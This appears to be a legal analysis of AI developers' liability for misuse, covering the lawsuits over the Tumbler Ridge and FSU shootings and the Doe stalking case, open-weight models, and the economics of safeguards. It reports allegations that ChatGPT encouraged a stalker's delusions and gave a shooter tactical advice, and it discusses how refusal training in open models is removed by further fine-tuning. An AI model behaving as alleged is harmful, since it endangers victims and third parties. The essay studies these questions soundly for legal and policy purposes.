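After OpenAI closed Van Rootselaar's account, she opened a second one, which the company says it discovered only after her name became public. Mother Jones' *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting* describes a suit concerning Maya Gebala, a 12-year-old who was catastrophically injured by the gunfire. The suit alleges that an OpenAI help page explained how people with deactivated accounts could re-register "immediately" with another email address. This allegation avoids the bystander rule more easily than a complaint that OpenAI stayed silent, because it concerns something the company did. But it may fail on causation, because the public does not know what Van Rootselaar discussed on the second account.

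O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI would report the June account if it discovered the account today, because its new criteria allow for users who never spell out a target, a method and a date. A federal court would probably exclude evidence of that change if OpenAI made it after the shooting. But in her letter, written 16 days after the shooting, O'Leary dated the work on the new criteria to "several months ago". If they were in force before February, the plaintiffs can ask why OpenAI did not apply them to accounts it had already closed. Canada's AI minister later asked for a similar review of every message flagged in the past year, according to Osman's *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (2026).

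### The 41 lawsuits

Seven victims' families sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a San Francisco federal court in April 2026, a few days after Altman apologised to the town of Tumbler Ridge for not alerting the police. Thirty people who were at the school filed suits on 2 September. British Columbia then brought its own suit over the failure to notify the authorities, according to Moon's *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). Other suits, including one by the school district, brought the total to 41.

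OpenAI first tried to move the dispute to Canada. In its September motions, it argued that the shooting raised questions about British Columbia's policing, mental-health treatment, gun regulation and schools, and that the witnesses and records were there (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The plaintiffs replied that nearly everyone who had reviewed the account worked in California, and that British Columbia's wrongful-death rules would let some families recover little more than funeral costs. Both sides have a point. Staff in an American office decided not to call the police, but a court will also have to ask what the Canadian police would have done with a report eight months before the attack. If officers would only have visited and left, OpenAI's silence may not have caused the deaths.

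On 18 November OpenAI and Altman asked the judge to dismiss all 41 suits. They raise the First Amendment defence and also argue that they had no duty to warn the police. Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, relies on *Tarasoff*, arguing that ChatGPT acted like a therapist for some users, including Van Rootselaar. The Gebala suit makes a similar claim and cites Altman's remark that young people use ChatGPT "as a therapist, a life coach". The defendants answer that neither they nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist under California law.

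The lack of a licence does not fully answer the claim, because it would be odd for an unlicensed therapist to owe less care than a licensed one. But the comparison with therapy is still weak, because a company that owed a therapist's duties to everyone who confides in its chatbot would owe them to millions of people it had never examined. *Thompson* is another obstacle unless Van Rootselaar's messages identified her victims. The plaintiffs have a better argument based on OpenAI's review. Its staff had looked at one person's messages, judged her dangerous enough to ban and, on the plaintiffs' account, thought the threat credible. A judge could find a duty on those facts without deciding that ChatGPT practises psychology.

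### The Florida State University shooting

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people and injured several others at Florida State University. The accused, Phoenix Ikner, had been using ChatGPT. The widow of one victim is suing OpenAI, and in August 2026 a survivor sued the company and more than a dozen affiliates, as Sutton reports in *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack* (2026).

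OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360. That argument is stronger here than in the Tumbler Ridge cases, where its own staff had reviewed the account. OpenAI says it identified an account associated with the gunman after the attack and then gave information to the police. According to chat logs that Mother Jones obtained, ChatGPT gave him tactical advice just before he opened fire. No reviewer could have read those messages and called the police in time. The victims would need to point to earlier warning signs or argue that ChatGPT should have refused to answer. The second argument faces stronger free-speech objections.

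Florida also opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI after prosecutors read Ikner's conversations with ChatGPT, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. OpenAI denies wrongdoing. Prosecutors would normally have to prove a guilty state of mind, and the chatbot's answers alone would be unlikely to prove that.

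Florida does not have to establish a duty to warn the police about Ikner in its civil suit, filed in June 2026, because it is suing for deceptive trade practices. It alleges that OpenAI and Altman concealed ChatGPT's risks and marketed it as safe, including for children. In September a federal judge sent the case back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). According to Bernard and Hendrix, many of the allegations made by the eight states that sued OpenAI in October echo those states' earlier claims against Meta.

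### Doe v. OpenAI

A stalking victim suing OpenAI as Jane Doe has brought the clearest example of a negligent entrustment claim. Her complaint, filed by Edelson PC in April 2026, concerns a former boyfriend who had come to believe, with ChatGPT's encouragement, that he had found a cure for sleep apnea. She alleges that he used the chatbot to write dozens of fake psychological reports about her, one of which gave her an "integrity score" of 26%, and sent them to her family, friends and clients.

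According to the complaint, OpenAI deactivated the user's account on 28 August 2025 for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity and rejected his appeal the same day. The next day it restored his access and apologised. He then emailed OpenAI's safety team a link to a report that gave Doe's full name. On 13 November Doe wrote to the company, identified him as her stalker and asked it to ban him permanently. OpenAI's support staff called her report "extremely serious and troubling", but she says she heard nothing more. His threats grew worse until the police arrested him in January.

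If these allegations are true, OpenAI had far more information than most suppliers do. It would resemble a car-hire company that banned a dangerous driver, gave him back the keys the next day and then ignored a letter from his intended victim. But section 390 covers physical harm, and Doe mainly alleges severe distress and damage to her reputation and career. Her ordinary negligence claim may therefore be more useful, and she relied on it when she asked for an emergency order.

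Some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. Doe has not seen the chat logs and bases her account largely on emails and on documents that the man sent her. She alleges that the reviewer who restored the account in August had access to conversations titled "Violence list expansion" and "Fetal suffocation calculation". But she learned of those titles from a screenshot he sent in late September, so they may not have existed at the time of the review. Eugene Volokh, in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Should Court Order OpenAI to Cut off ChatGPT Access by Mentally Ill* (2026), guesses that the second title refers to the man's theory that sleep apnea in pregnant women suffocates fetuses. The complaint supports this reading, because it lists a file of his called "Fetal Asphyxiation from Maternal Sleep Apnea", so the title may not refer to a plan for violence.

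On 13 April Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the account suspended until 6 May and to give Doe's lawyers the chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). OpenAI said it suspended the account on 8 April, when it first learned of the situation. That statement is hard to reconcile with the reply Doe says she received in November.

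The order was a temporary emergency measure and did not decide whether OpenAI had been negligent. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) reports that OpenAI cited *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017) at the hearing. In that case, the Supreme Court struck down a law barring registered sex offenders from social media. Volokh was also troubled that the man losing access had no chance to be heard. A company that chooses to close an account raises no such First Amendment problem.

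### What a company has to know

A duty based on knowledge needs a definition of knowledge. An automated flag is weak evidence, because a classifier (a program that sorts messages into categories) can flag a scene from a thriller as a real plan. A reviewer's conclusion that a threat is credible is much stronger evidence, as is a detailed complaint from a victim, which the company can receive without reading anyone's private messages. General awareness that some users are violent should not be enough, since every large developer has it. *Cox* protects companies even when they know about particular wrongdoers, but it is a copyright decision and does not settle what reasonable care requires.

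A company that knows a user is dangerous could close the account, block attempts to open another, restrict what the model will discuss with that user, or call the police. If the user has threatened someone identifiable, it could also warn that person. Calling the police should need more evidence than suspending an account, because a mistaken police raid does more damage than a mistaken suspension. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a similar progression, in which automated systems flag accounts, trained staff review them in context, and a few cases go to investigators, who notify the police if the risk is imminent and credible.

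A company that waits until violence is imminent before acting will miss people who plan slowly. Poddar killed Tarasoff about two months after he spoke to his psychologist, and Van Rootselaar attacked the school eight months after her ban. However, a lower threshold would cover many more people who never become violent.

### Monitoring, false alarms and privacy

If a company becomes liable only once it knows a user is dangerous, it can reduce its liability by learning less about its users. It could switch off its classifiers, delete its logs sooner or tell reviewers not to write down their suspicions. A company with a careful safety team would then face more lawsuits than a rival that never looked for dangerous users.

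The usual reply is that courts can hold a company responsible for what a reasonable company would have found. *Tarasoff* covers dangers that a therapist should have recognised. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive weather reports, even though few tugs carried radios at the time. By the same reasoning, a developer could not use its choice not to scan for threats as a defence.

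The case for requiring developers to discover dangerous users is sound, but such a duty would in effect require them to monitor everyone. A jury that knows a user went on to harm someone may think almost any amount of monitoring too little. A reasonable limit would be to require automated scanning for serious violence, human review of the most serious flags, and prompt attention to victims' complaints, without requiring staff to read ordinary conversations.

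American law on child sexual abuse material offers a partial comparison. It requires online services to report this material when they know of it, but not to search for it. Many search anyway, and OpenAI reports what it identifies to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. A duty that depends on knowledge therefore doesn't always stop companies from looking. But software can match known illegal images very accurately, which it cannot do with conversations about violence.

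False alarms could easily outnumber real threats. Suppose a service has 500 million users, 100 of whom are planning an attack. Its classifier catches 90 of them but also wrongly flags one in every 10,000 other users, or about 50,000 harmless people. If human reviewers dismissed 99% of the false alarms and passed on 80 of the 90 real cases, the police would still receive about six false reports for every true one. That might be acceptable if officers only made discreet enquiries, but less so if they arrived with guns at the home of a novelist or a mentally ill teenager.

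OpenAI's published figures give little indication of how often it refers users to the police on its own initiative, because they cover only requests from the authorities. In the second half of 2025, it received 224 government requests for user data other than the content of conversations, 75 for content and 10 emergency requests. It disclosed data in response to only one of the emergency requests. Without the number of flags, referrals and false alarms, neither a court nor the public can tell whether OpenAI's threshold for referral is too high.

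Fear of being reported could also stop troubled people from saying anything. The economist Griffin Edwards compared American states that introduced warning duties for therapists at different times, and estimated in 2014 that mandatory duties raised homicides by about 5%, possibly because patients avoided treatment or therapists avoided dangerous patients. One study cannot settle the matter, since many things affect murder rates, and a chatbot is a poor substitute for treatment. But it is a reason not to assume that more reports mean fewer deaths. BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* reports that experts in Canada urged similar caution when the government threatened a new reporting law.

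Leaving the decision to companies also has problems. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, complained to NPR that the only people examining these safety systems "are the same people who make money from it". CIPPIC, a Canadian law clinic, says that restricting access to chatbots would not settle what a company must do after it detects alarming behaviour. A court can answer that question in a negligence case, but only after someone has been hurt and only on the facts of that case.

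### The duty in the three test cases

In the chatbot case, the families have a stronger claim under a knowledge-based duty than under the rules for inducement or gun suppliers. The automated flag may not prove knowledge, but it gave the company a reason to review the account. A reviewer who opened it during the following weeks would have found messages about killing people, followed by questions about crowds, timing and weapons. A jury could reasonably decide that the company should have suspended the user. It would be harder to show that the company should have called the police, particularly if he never named a place or a victim. Causation would remain a problem, because he could have opened another account.

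In the image case, the duty begins when the company receives a credible complaint about a particular subscriber. If it keeps serving him, anyone he makes pictures of afterwards has a good argument that the company was careless. But many victims will not know which tool or account to complain about, since abusers post the pictures under false names. Complaints about individual subscribers also work badly when abuse is widespread. Owen and Hayes, in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, put the number of non-consensual sexualised images made with Grok in January 2026 in the millions. A company facing abuse on that scale needs to change the tool, because closing accounts one at a time will not keep up.

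In the open-weight case, the developer has no accounts to review, and it has no duty to act on warnings it could not have received. The hospital and the patient would have to argue that the developer was careless when it published the model.

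## Open-weight models, later modification and the supply chain

A developer that publishes its model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds, can no longer monitor, repair or withdraw it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call release one-directional because a company can publish a closed model's weights later but cannot recall them afterwards. If the developer finds a flaw, it can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it. The developer also cannot trace a fraud to a particular copy.

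Once one capable group removes an open-weight model's refusals, it can share the altered version with people who could not have made it themselves. Some developers let customers fine-tune hosted models, which can also weaken safeguards, but those developers can still intervene.

### How long safeguards last

Developers usually train a model to refuse harmful requests after building its general abilities, and further training can undo this. *Deep Ignorance* and other recent studies examine whether developers can prevent it. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) tested six defences and found that they weakened as training continued. The developer must choose its defence before release, without knowing how long an attacker will train the model. A developer that tells a court its safeguards survived testing has therefore shown only that they withstood the amount of training the testers tried.

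Leaving dangerous material out of the training data works better, because the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that models trained without certain material related to biological threats withstood more retraining than any earlier study it surveyed had attempted. The paper reports no loss of performance on unrelated tasks, but notes that a user can still supply the missing information. Filtering out material about hacking would also hamper people who defend against it. A November update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* described the techniques for making open-weight models safer as "immature".

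Safeguards can also fail by accident. A company that fine-tunes a model on harmless documents may weaken its refusals without noticing.

### How far behind the open models are

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open-weight models trail hosted ones by finding when a hosted model first matched each open model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap is wider in hacking ability, where the leading open model, Z.AI's GLM-5.3, is six to seven months behind the best hosted models, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

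A developer that publishes a model's weights may well be the first to offer a capability without supervising its use, though others have usually offered the same capability already.

### Component suppliers

Product liability law has rules for dividing responsibility among the companies that make and sell a product. Section 5 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability covers companies that supply components for others' products. The supplier is liable if the component is itself defective and the defect causes the harm. It is also liable if it "substantially participates" in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration makes the product defective, and that defect causes the harm.

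Tennessee's Supreme Court adopted this rule in *McArthur Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation* (2001). Davis lost three fingers and half a thumb in a metal press at a microwave-oven factory. Komatsu had fitted the press with a light beam that stopped the machine when anything crossed it, but the factory's layout put a robot in the beam's path, so the beam had to be off for the line to run. Justice Frank Drowota explained that a supplier should not have to scrutinise products it had no part in developing. Giving technical advice about a component is not substantial participation, but helping to adapt the finished product's design to accept the component can be.

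The rule suits a developer whose model goes into an ordinary product. Suppose a start-up builds a voice-cloning app on an open-weight speech model and never checks whose voices its customers upload. The model's developer would not be liable for frauds committed with the app merely because the app contains its model. The developer might be liable if its engineers had helped design the upload page.

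Companies that build and modify a model may each blame the other for harm. Yew and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Break It Till You Make It*, describe a copyright version of this problem. One company trains a music model on a catalogue that includes Ariana Grande's songs, another fine-tunes it on public-domain tunes, and the result imitates one of her hits. Each can plausibly deny copying her, although a single company that did both might well be liable. Yew and Hadfield-Menell would give the first company a duty to evaluate downstream uses. In injury cases, Section 5 already closes part of this gap because a supplier is always liable for a defect in the component itself. The dispute is then over whether a model is defective because anyone can remove its refusals.

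*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) notes that a contract can also settle which company bears the cost. But the contract does not bind a victim who never signed it.

The component rule has a limit that may help victims. In *Ramos v. Brenntag Specialties, Inc.* (2016), a foundry worker blamed his lung disease on fumes and dust from materials his employer had bought. The Supreme Court of California refused to apply the rule because he alleged that the materials themselves had injured him, rather than a finished product made from them. A victim of an altered model could argue the same, since a model without its refusals is still recognisably the developer's. However, the foundry's suppliers intended their materials to be used the way the foundry used them, whereas few developers intend their models to be used for crime. The worker also still had to prove that the materials were defective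 or lacked a proper warning.

### Raw materials and expert buyers

California gives suppliers of raw materials extra protection if four conditions are met. The Supreme Court of California listed them in *Webb v. Special Electric Co., Inc* (2016), drawing on a case about silicone in breast implants. The material must not be inherently dangerous, the supplier must sell it in bulk to a sophisticated buyer, the buyer must substantially change it, and the supplier must have only a limited role in making the finished product.

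The reasoning behind this defence seems to fit general-purpose AI, because a supplier whose material has countless uses cannot become an expert in all of them. But the Restatement's examples are sand, gravel and kerosene, raw materials that cannot be defectively designed, whereas a developer designs its model in detail, down to which questions it refuses. A model that anyone can download also goes to criminals as well as expert companies.

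*Webb* itself concerned a different defence, the sophisticated-intermediary doctrine. Under this doctrine, a supplier can meet its duty to warn users by warning the buyer, or by selling to a buyer that already knows the danger, but only if it actually and reasonably relies on the buyer to pass the warning on. Special Electric had brokered sales of asbestos to Johns-Manville, the country's largest manufacturer of asbestos products, and William Webb developed a fatal cancer after handling Johns-Manville's pipes. Johns-Manville knew as much about asbestos as any company in America, yet the court upheld a verdict that put 18% of the fault on Special Electric.

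The doctrine covers only warnings, but courts could extend its logic to safeguards. A developer might reasonably rely on an established medical-software company that has promised to keep the model's filters on, but it cannot reasonably rely on an anonymous downloader for anything. The more serious the possible harm, the more the developer should check.

### Altered products

The best American precedent for open-weight developers is *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980). A factory had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine, and a worker badly injured his hand. New York's highest court held that a manufacturer is not responsible when someone else destroys a key safety feature, "however foreseeable that modification may have been".

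The same court limited that rule in *Hoover v New Holland N. Am., Inc* (2014). The plastic shield on a tractor-powered post-hole digger had broken after years of use, and a farmer had removed it. The machine later caught a 16-year-old girl's jacket and severed her arm. A jury awarded her about $8.8 million, and the court let the verdict stand because she had evidence that the shield was badly designed. Her expert had proposed a steel shield, or a guard that the digger would not run without.

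Wilensky, Schaerf and Kelly (2014), in *Foreseeability and the Erosion of the Material Alteration Defense*, say that *Hoover* brought New York closer to other states, where juries more often decide such cases. Comments in the Restatement also allow liability for foreseeable alteration, according to In Compliance's *When Is Misuse Reasonably Foreseeable?*

Criminals who strip out a model's refusals look more like the factory in *Robinson*, because they set out to defeat a working safeguard. But the developer knows that the safeguard is flimsy, as the shield in *Hoover* was. The victims still lack a sturdier alternative like the steel shield in *Hoover*. Unless they can name one that would have left the model useful, as New Jersey says it can for Glock's pistols, *Robinson* should protect the developer.

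A manufacturer can still have a duty to warn when the design claim fails. In *Liriano v. Hobart Corp.*, as Pfotenhauer recounts, a worker lost his hand in a meat grinder after his employer had removed the guard, and the grinder carried no warning about using it without one. New York courts cite the case for the rule that a manufacturer may have to warn about a product that someone else has substantially modified. A warning could help a company that accidentally weakens its model's refusals through fine-tuning. A developer that knows this can happen should tell its downstream users to test the model again after fine-tuning.

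### The European rules

Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, the manufacturer of a defective component can be liable alongside the manufacturer of the finished product. The component's manufacturer has a defence if the fault lay in the finished product's design or in instructions from the finished product's manufacturer. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and supplies it or puts it into service, also counts as a manufacturer. That person is not liable for defects in parts the modification did not affect.

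Where no product-safety rule sets a threshold, a modification is substantial if it increases the risk and changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way not foreseen in the original risk assessment. Oddly, this could make it harder for a conscientious developer that predicted that others would remove its model's refusals to argue that the altered model is someone else's product than for a developer that never considered the possibility.

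The Directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If a company builds a volunteer's free code into a product it sells, the company, not the volunteer, is liable for defects in the code. Supply is commercial if the supplier charges a price or, in most cases, requires personal data in return. It is less clear whether the exemption applies when a large company gives away a model to attract customers to its paid services. Many such models may not count as open source. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable releases and found that none included the information about training data that the usual definition requires.

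Under the Directive, a company that merely distributes a product is generally liable only if the victim cannot identify a responsible manufacturer or importer in the EU and the distributor fails to name one. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) therefore goes too far in arguing that the Directive would also make cloud providers and hosting platforms liable for inadequate safeguards. Distributor liability could still matter a good deal for Chinese models.

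Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on the EU's AI Act, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. Its regulatory duties are then limited to its changes. Removing a model's refusals takes far less computing power than that. The threshold is a sensible way to spare small firms paperwork, but it would be a bad test of liability because it doesn't take into account how dangerous a modification is.

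### Should publishing the weights be enough?

The case for holding developers liable starts with the developer's choice to publish the model, knowing that somebody would remove the refusals and that it could never recall the model. The criminals usually cannot be found or have no money, so if the developer pays nothing, the hospital and its patients bear a loss they did nothing to cause. The developer would have had more control if it had kept the model on its own servers. Even *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes using tort law to govern frontier developers, accepts that closed models can always have stronger safeguards.

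That paper's objection is that plaintiffs in tort cases sue the defendant with the most money, who may not be the most to blame. Open release makes this worse, because a developer earns nothing from most downloads and cannot raise its prices to cover claims. It also cannot estimate its liability when thousands of strangers are making their own versions. If it were liable for all of them, its safest choice would be to publish nothing.

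That would be a real loss, because some research into how models work requires the weights, and a hospital can run an open model on its own computers without sending patient records elsewhere. Security teams can adapt one to look for weaknesses in their own systems. Mozilla describes a New Zealand broadcaster building speech models for te reo Māori, a language with little commercial market, and East African farmers who diagnose cassava disease on phones with no signal. It also reports that the best open model costs 60% as much as the leading closed one and scores only three points lower, which gives closed developers some competition.

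American liability might also lead companies such as Amazon to stop publishing weights while criminals continue to download Chinese models such as Kimi. The strongest open-weight model is Chinese, and a victim could struggle to collect damages from a company with few assets in the United States. This limits what liability can achieve, but it is a poor reason to excuse a careless release by a company that a court can reach.

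### Measuring added risk

A middle position is to judge a release by how much danger it adds to what already exists, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls "marginal risk". Suppose criminals would break into 100 hospitals next year with existing tools, and 104 if a new model were released. A court would weigh only the four additional attacks against the model's benefits.

A court would have to decide what to compare an open-weight model with. Tse and colleagues recommend the most intensive testing for models that exceed the best closed ones and lighter measures for models well below them. That is a reasonable way to allocate a safety team's time, but it could mislead a court, because a hosted model that can plan a break-in may refuse to, and its developer may notice and close the account. A fairer comparison is with what criminals could already use without supervision on the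 release date, including older open models with their refusals removed, ordinary hacking tools, and hosted models to the extent that jailbreaks worked.

Experts could then give each set of tools the same tasks on a test network and compare success rates, time and cost. Developers already make similar comparisons. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that OpenAI tested its open model gpt-oss-120b on biological risks before releasing it in August 2025. The model scored only 1.2 percentage points below one of OpenAI's frontier closed models, but other open models scored about the same, so on that evidence the release added little to what was already available. If a developer skipped such a comparison, a jury could reasonably treat the omission as carelessness.

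Test scores are still a poor measure of how many crimes result, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) acknowledges that the added risk of open models over closed ones remains unclear. The 2026 safety report also warns that small increases in risk accumulate. Ten releases that each raised the number of attacks by 4% would together raise it by nearly half, though every developer could truthfully say that its own share was small. Courts could partly correct for this by considering a developer's successive releases together, but they would have no good way to handle releases from ten separate companies.

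A hospital suing the developer would also have to prove causation. In the example, only four of the 104 attacks would not have happened without the release. Without other evidence, a hospital could show only about a 4% probability that its attack was one of the four, and it needs to show more than 50%. A careless developer could therefore owe nobody anything. To win, the hospital would need evidence about its own attack, such as proof that the criminals had tried older tools and failed.

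### The open-weight case, rule by rule

In the open-weight case, the component rule would protect the developer, which took no part in making the altered version, unless the original model was defective. A court following *Ramos* might decide that the rule does not apply, but the hospital and the patient would still have to prove a defect. The raw-material defence fits badly, since the developer did not sell to a sophisticated buyer. The sophisticated-intermediary defence also fails, because the developer had no intermediary to rely on between itself and the criminals. However, no warning would have stopped the attack.

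Substantial modification is the developer's best defence. In New York it would probably succeed under *Robinson*, unless the victims could show, as in *Hoover*, that a sturdier safeguard was available. Other states may leave more to the jury. Under New Mexico's model instruction for component suppliers, NMOneSource's *Strict products liability; component part*, a substantial change relieves the supplier only if the change itself helped to cause the harm. The defence would be weaker there if the criminals could have got the same help by using a simple jailbreak on the unaltered model.

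In Europe, the patient could claim only if the developer released the model commercially. The criminals might count as manufacturers of the altered model, but that does not help her while nobody can find them. Her best argument that the original model was defective is that its refusals were so easy to remove.

An ordinary negligence claim depends mostly on timing. If equally capable models without refusals were already circulating, the release made little difference and the claim should fail. If this was the first open model that could carry out such an attack, the victims can ask why the developer did not test for that, or why it did not give hospitals a head start. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.AI let vetted security partners evaluate GLM-5.3 before it published the weights. A similar delay would have been a small burden on the developer and might have let the hospital fix the weakness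 first. The victims would also have to prove that the criminals used this model rather than another, and the developer has no logs to help them.

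## How liability affects safeguards and useful capability

A developer that expects to pay for misuse has a reason to prevent it, but a filter that blocks criminals will also block some nurses, novelists and security staff. A good liability rule would lead the developer to adopt the safeguards that do more good than harm and leave out the rest. Economists have long studied the same problem with cars, factories and medicines, and much of their work applies to AI.

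### The Hand formula

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand had to decide whether a barge owner was careless because nobody was on board when the barge broke loose. He reasoned that people should take a precaution when its burden (B) is less than the probability of the loss (P) times the size of the loss (L). For example, a $10,000 fence is required if it would remove a 1% chance of a $5m injury, because P × L is $50,000.

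Judges and juries seldom do this arithmetic, but Shavell (2002) argues in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* that they act roughly as if they did, because they demand more care when harm is more likely, larger or easier to prevent. The risk-utility test for product designs involves a similar comparison.

The formula works only if the court applies it to each increase in care separately. In Shavell's example, moderate care costs 3 and cuts expected losses from 15 to 10, so it is worth taking. High care costs another 3 but cuts expected losses by only 2 more. Moderate care is therefore best, even though it allows more accidents than high care would.

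B also has to include every burden the precaution creates. The burden of a guard on a factory machine falls mostly on the manufacturer, which pays for the steel, but the largest burden of an AI filter may fall on lawful users who don't get an answer. Most of that loss never appears in the developer's accounts.

### A worked example

Suppose misuse of a model causes $500m of harm a year, and lawful use is worth $20bn a year. The developer captures 10% of that $20bn through its prices, and users keep the rest.

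The developer could adopt Safeguard A, which costs $40m a year, prevents $300m of harm and blocks 0.5% of lawful use, worth $100m. Society gains $300m and gives up $140m, so A is a good idea. The developer could then add Safeguard B, which costs $20m, prevents another $100m of harm and blocks a further 2.5% of lawful use, worth $500m. Society would gain $100m and give up $520m, so B is a bad idea.

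The developer's own costs differ because it loses only a tenth of the value of the blocked use. A costs it $50m ($40m plus $10m in lost revenue), and B costs it $70m ($20m plus $50m in lost revenue).

Without liability, the developer adopts neither safeguard, since both cost it money and other people suffer the harm. Under strict liability it adopts both, because A saves it $300m in damages and B saves it $100m. Under negligence it adopts only A, if the court counts the blocked lawful use as part of B's burden. The table shows the yearly totals in millions of dollars.

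| Rule | Safeguards adopted | Remaining harm | Lawful use blocked | Cost of safeguards | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | None | 500 | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| Negligence | A | 200 | 100 | 40 | 340 |
| Strict liability | A and B | 100 | 600 | 60 | 760 |

In this example, strict liability is worse for society than no liability, but it is much better for the victims. Under strict liability, the developer compensates them for all the remaining harm, whereas under negligence they bear $200m of it themselves.

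These results would change with different numbers. If the developer captured more than 16% of the value of lawful use, safeguard B would cost it more than $100m, and it would leave B out even under strict liability. If B blocked less than 0.4% of lawful use instead of 2.5%, it would be worth adopting.

### What a court might leave out

The advantage of negligence disappears if the court counts only what the developer would have spent. B would then seem to cost $20m and prevent $100m of harm, so leaving it out would look careless. A victim's lawyer will naturally present the case this way to a jury that meets the victim but not the pharmacist who would have had to look up a dose somewhere else.

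A court that considered the safeguards only as a package would make a different mistake. Together, A and B cost society $660m and prevent $400m of harm, so the court might excuse the developer for adopting neither.

A developer that can't predict what the jury will count may add safeguards to avoid being found negligent. Suppose it adopts only A and knows it will have to pay for all $200m of the remaining harm if a jury finds it negligent for leaving out B. B costs $70m, so the developer will add it if it puts the chance of that verdict above 35%. Shavell describes the same behaviour in doctors, who may practise "defensive medicine" to avoid being found negligent by mistake.

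In *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013) argue that unpredictable courts discourage useful activity for this reason. The problem is worse when a company captures only part of the benefit it creates, as the developer does here. They suggest setting safety standards in advance and removing or reducing liability for companies that meet them. Those standards would help in the example only if the regulator left out B.

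### How much of an activity to allow

The Hand formula covers how carefully people do something, but accidents also depend on how much they do it. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, gives the example of a careful driver who goes out on a whim. She poses some risk to pedestrians however well she drives. Under negligence, she does not have to pay for an accident that happens despite her care, so she ignores that risk when she decides whether to go. Under strict liability, she pays for any accident she causes, so she goes only if the trip is worth the risk.

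If a business such as a taxi company is strictly liable, it raises fares to cover the accidents that careful driving does not prevent, and people take fewer taxis. Under a negligence rule, fares leave out the cost of those accidents, so people take too many taxis.

Courts could in principle ask whether a driver's trip was reasonable, but they rarely do. The law professor Gabriel Weil, a leading advocate of strict liability for AI, writes in *Your AI Breaks It?* that a court asks whether a driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether he needed such a large car. He expects courts to be equally reluctant to ask whether a company should have trained and released a model at all.

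This is a weakness of negligence, but strict liability can make a developer withdraw a feature that does more good than harm, if the developer captures little of the benefit. Suppose a voice-cloning feature causes $80m of fraud a year even with every reasonable safeguard, and the developer captures 10% of the feature's value. The developer should withdraw the feature if it is worth $50m a year in total and keep it if it is worth $500m. It keeps the feature in both cases under negligence and withdraws it in both under strict liability, because even the $500m feature would earn it only $50m against $80m of liability.

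Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that it forces companies to pay all the costs of an activity without receiving all its benefits. He thinks the objection is especially strong for general-purpose models because, like computers and the internet, they benefit many people who never pay the developer. One answer is that a business should close if it cannot pay for the damage it does. Ramakrishnan replies that liability also affects which markets a developer enters, so a company that could easily afford to stay in business might still leave out the features that are both most useful and most likely to lead to lawsuits.

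### When the developer cannot pay

Liability gives a company no financial reason to prevent harm beyond what its assets could pay for, which Shavell calls the judgment-proof problem. His example is a nuclear plant owner considering an extra concrete shell that would matter only in a disaster whose damages far exceeded the owner's net worth.

Suppose that a start-up with $1bn of assets releases a model that has a 1% chance each year of helping someone cause a $50bn catastrophe. The expected harm is $500m a year, but the start-up can lose only its $1bn, so its expected loss is $10m a year. If a safeguard would cut the risk by 60%, society should be willing to pay up to $300m a year for it. Under strict liability, the safeguard would save the start-up only $6m a year, so the start-up would refuse to pay more than that.

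A negligence rule can work slightly better here. If the safeguard counts as reasonable care, a start-up that adopts it avoids all liability and saves the full $10m. It would therefore buy an $8m safeguard under negligence that it would not buy under strict liability. Both amounts are tiny compared with the harm, so neither rule is enough for catastrophes on this scale.

Shavell lists several remedies for cases where a company can't pay for the harm it causes. A legislature can require a minimum level of assets or insurance, set safety rules directly, or use criminal penalties. It can also make a richer company liable if that company has some control over the one that can't pay. For an AI developer, the richer company could be a cloud provider or a large investor, though many of these have no practical way to supervise a model.

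Compulsory insurance encourages companies to improve their safeguards if the insurer checks those safeguards and charges less for better ones. If the insurer cannot tell good safeguards from bad ones, every company pays the same premium and insurance weakens the incentive to take care.

### What insurers are doing

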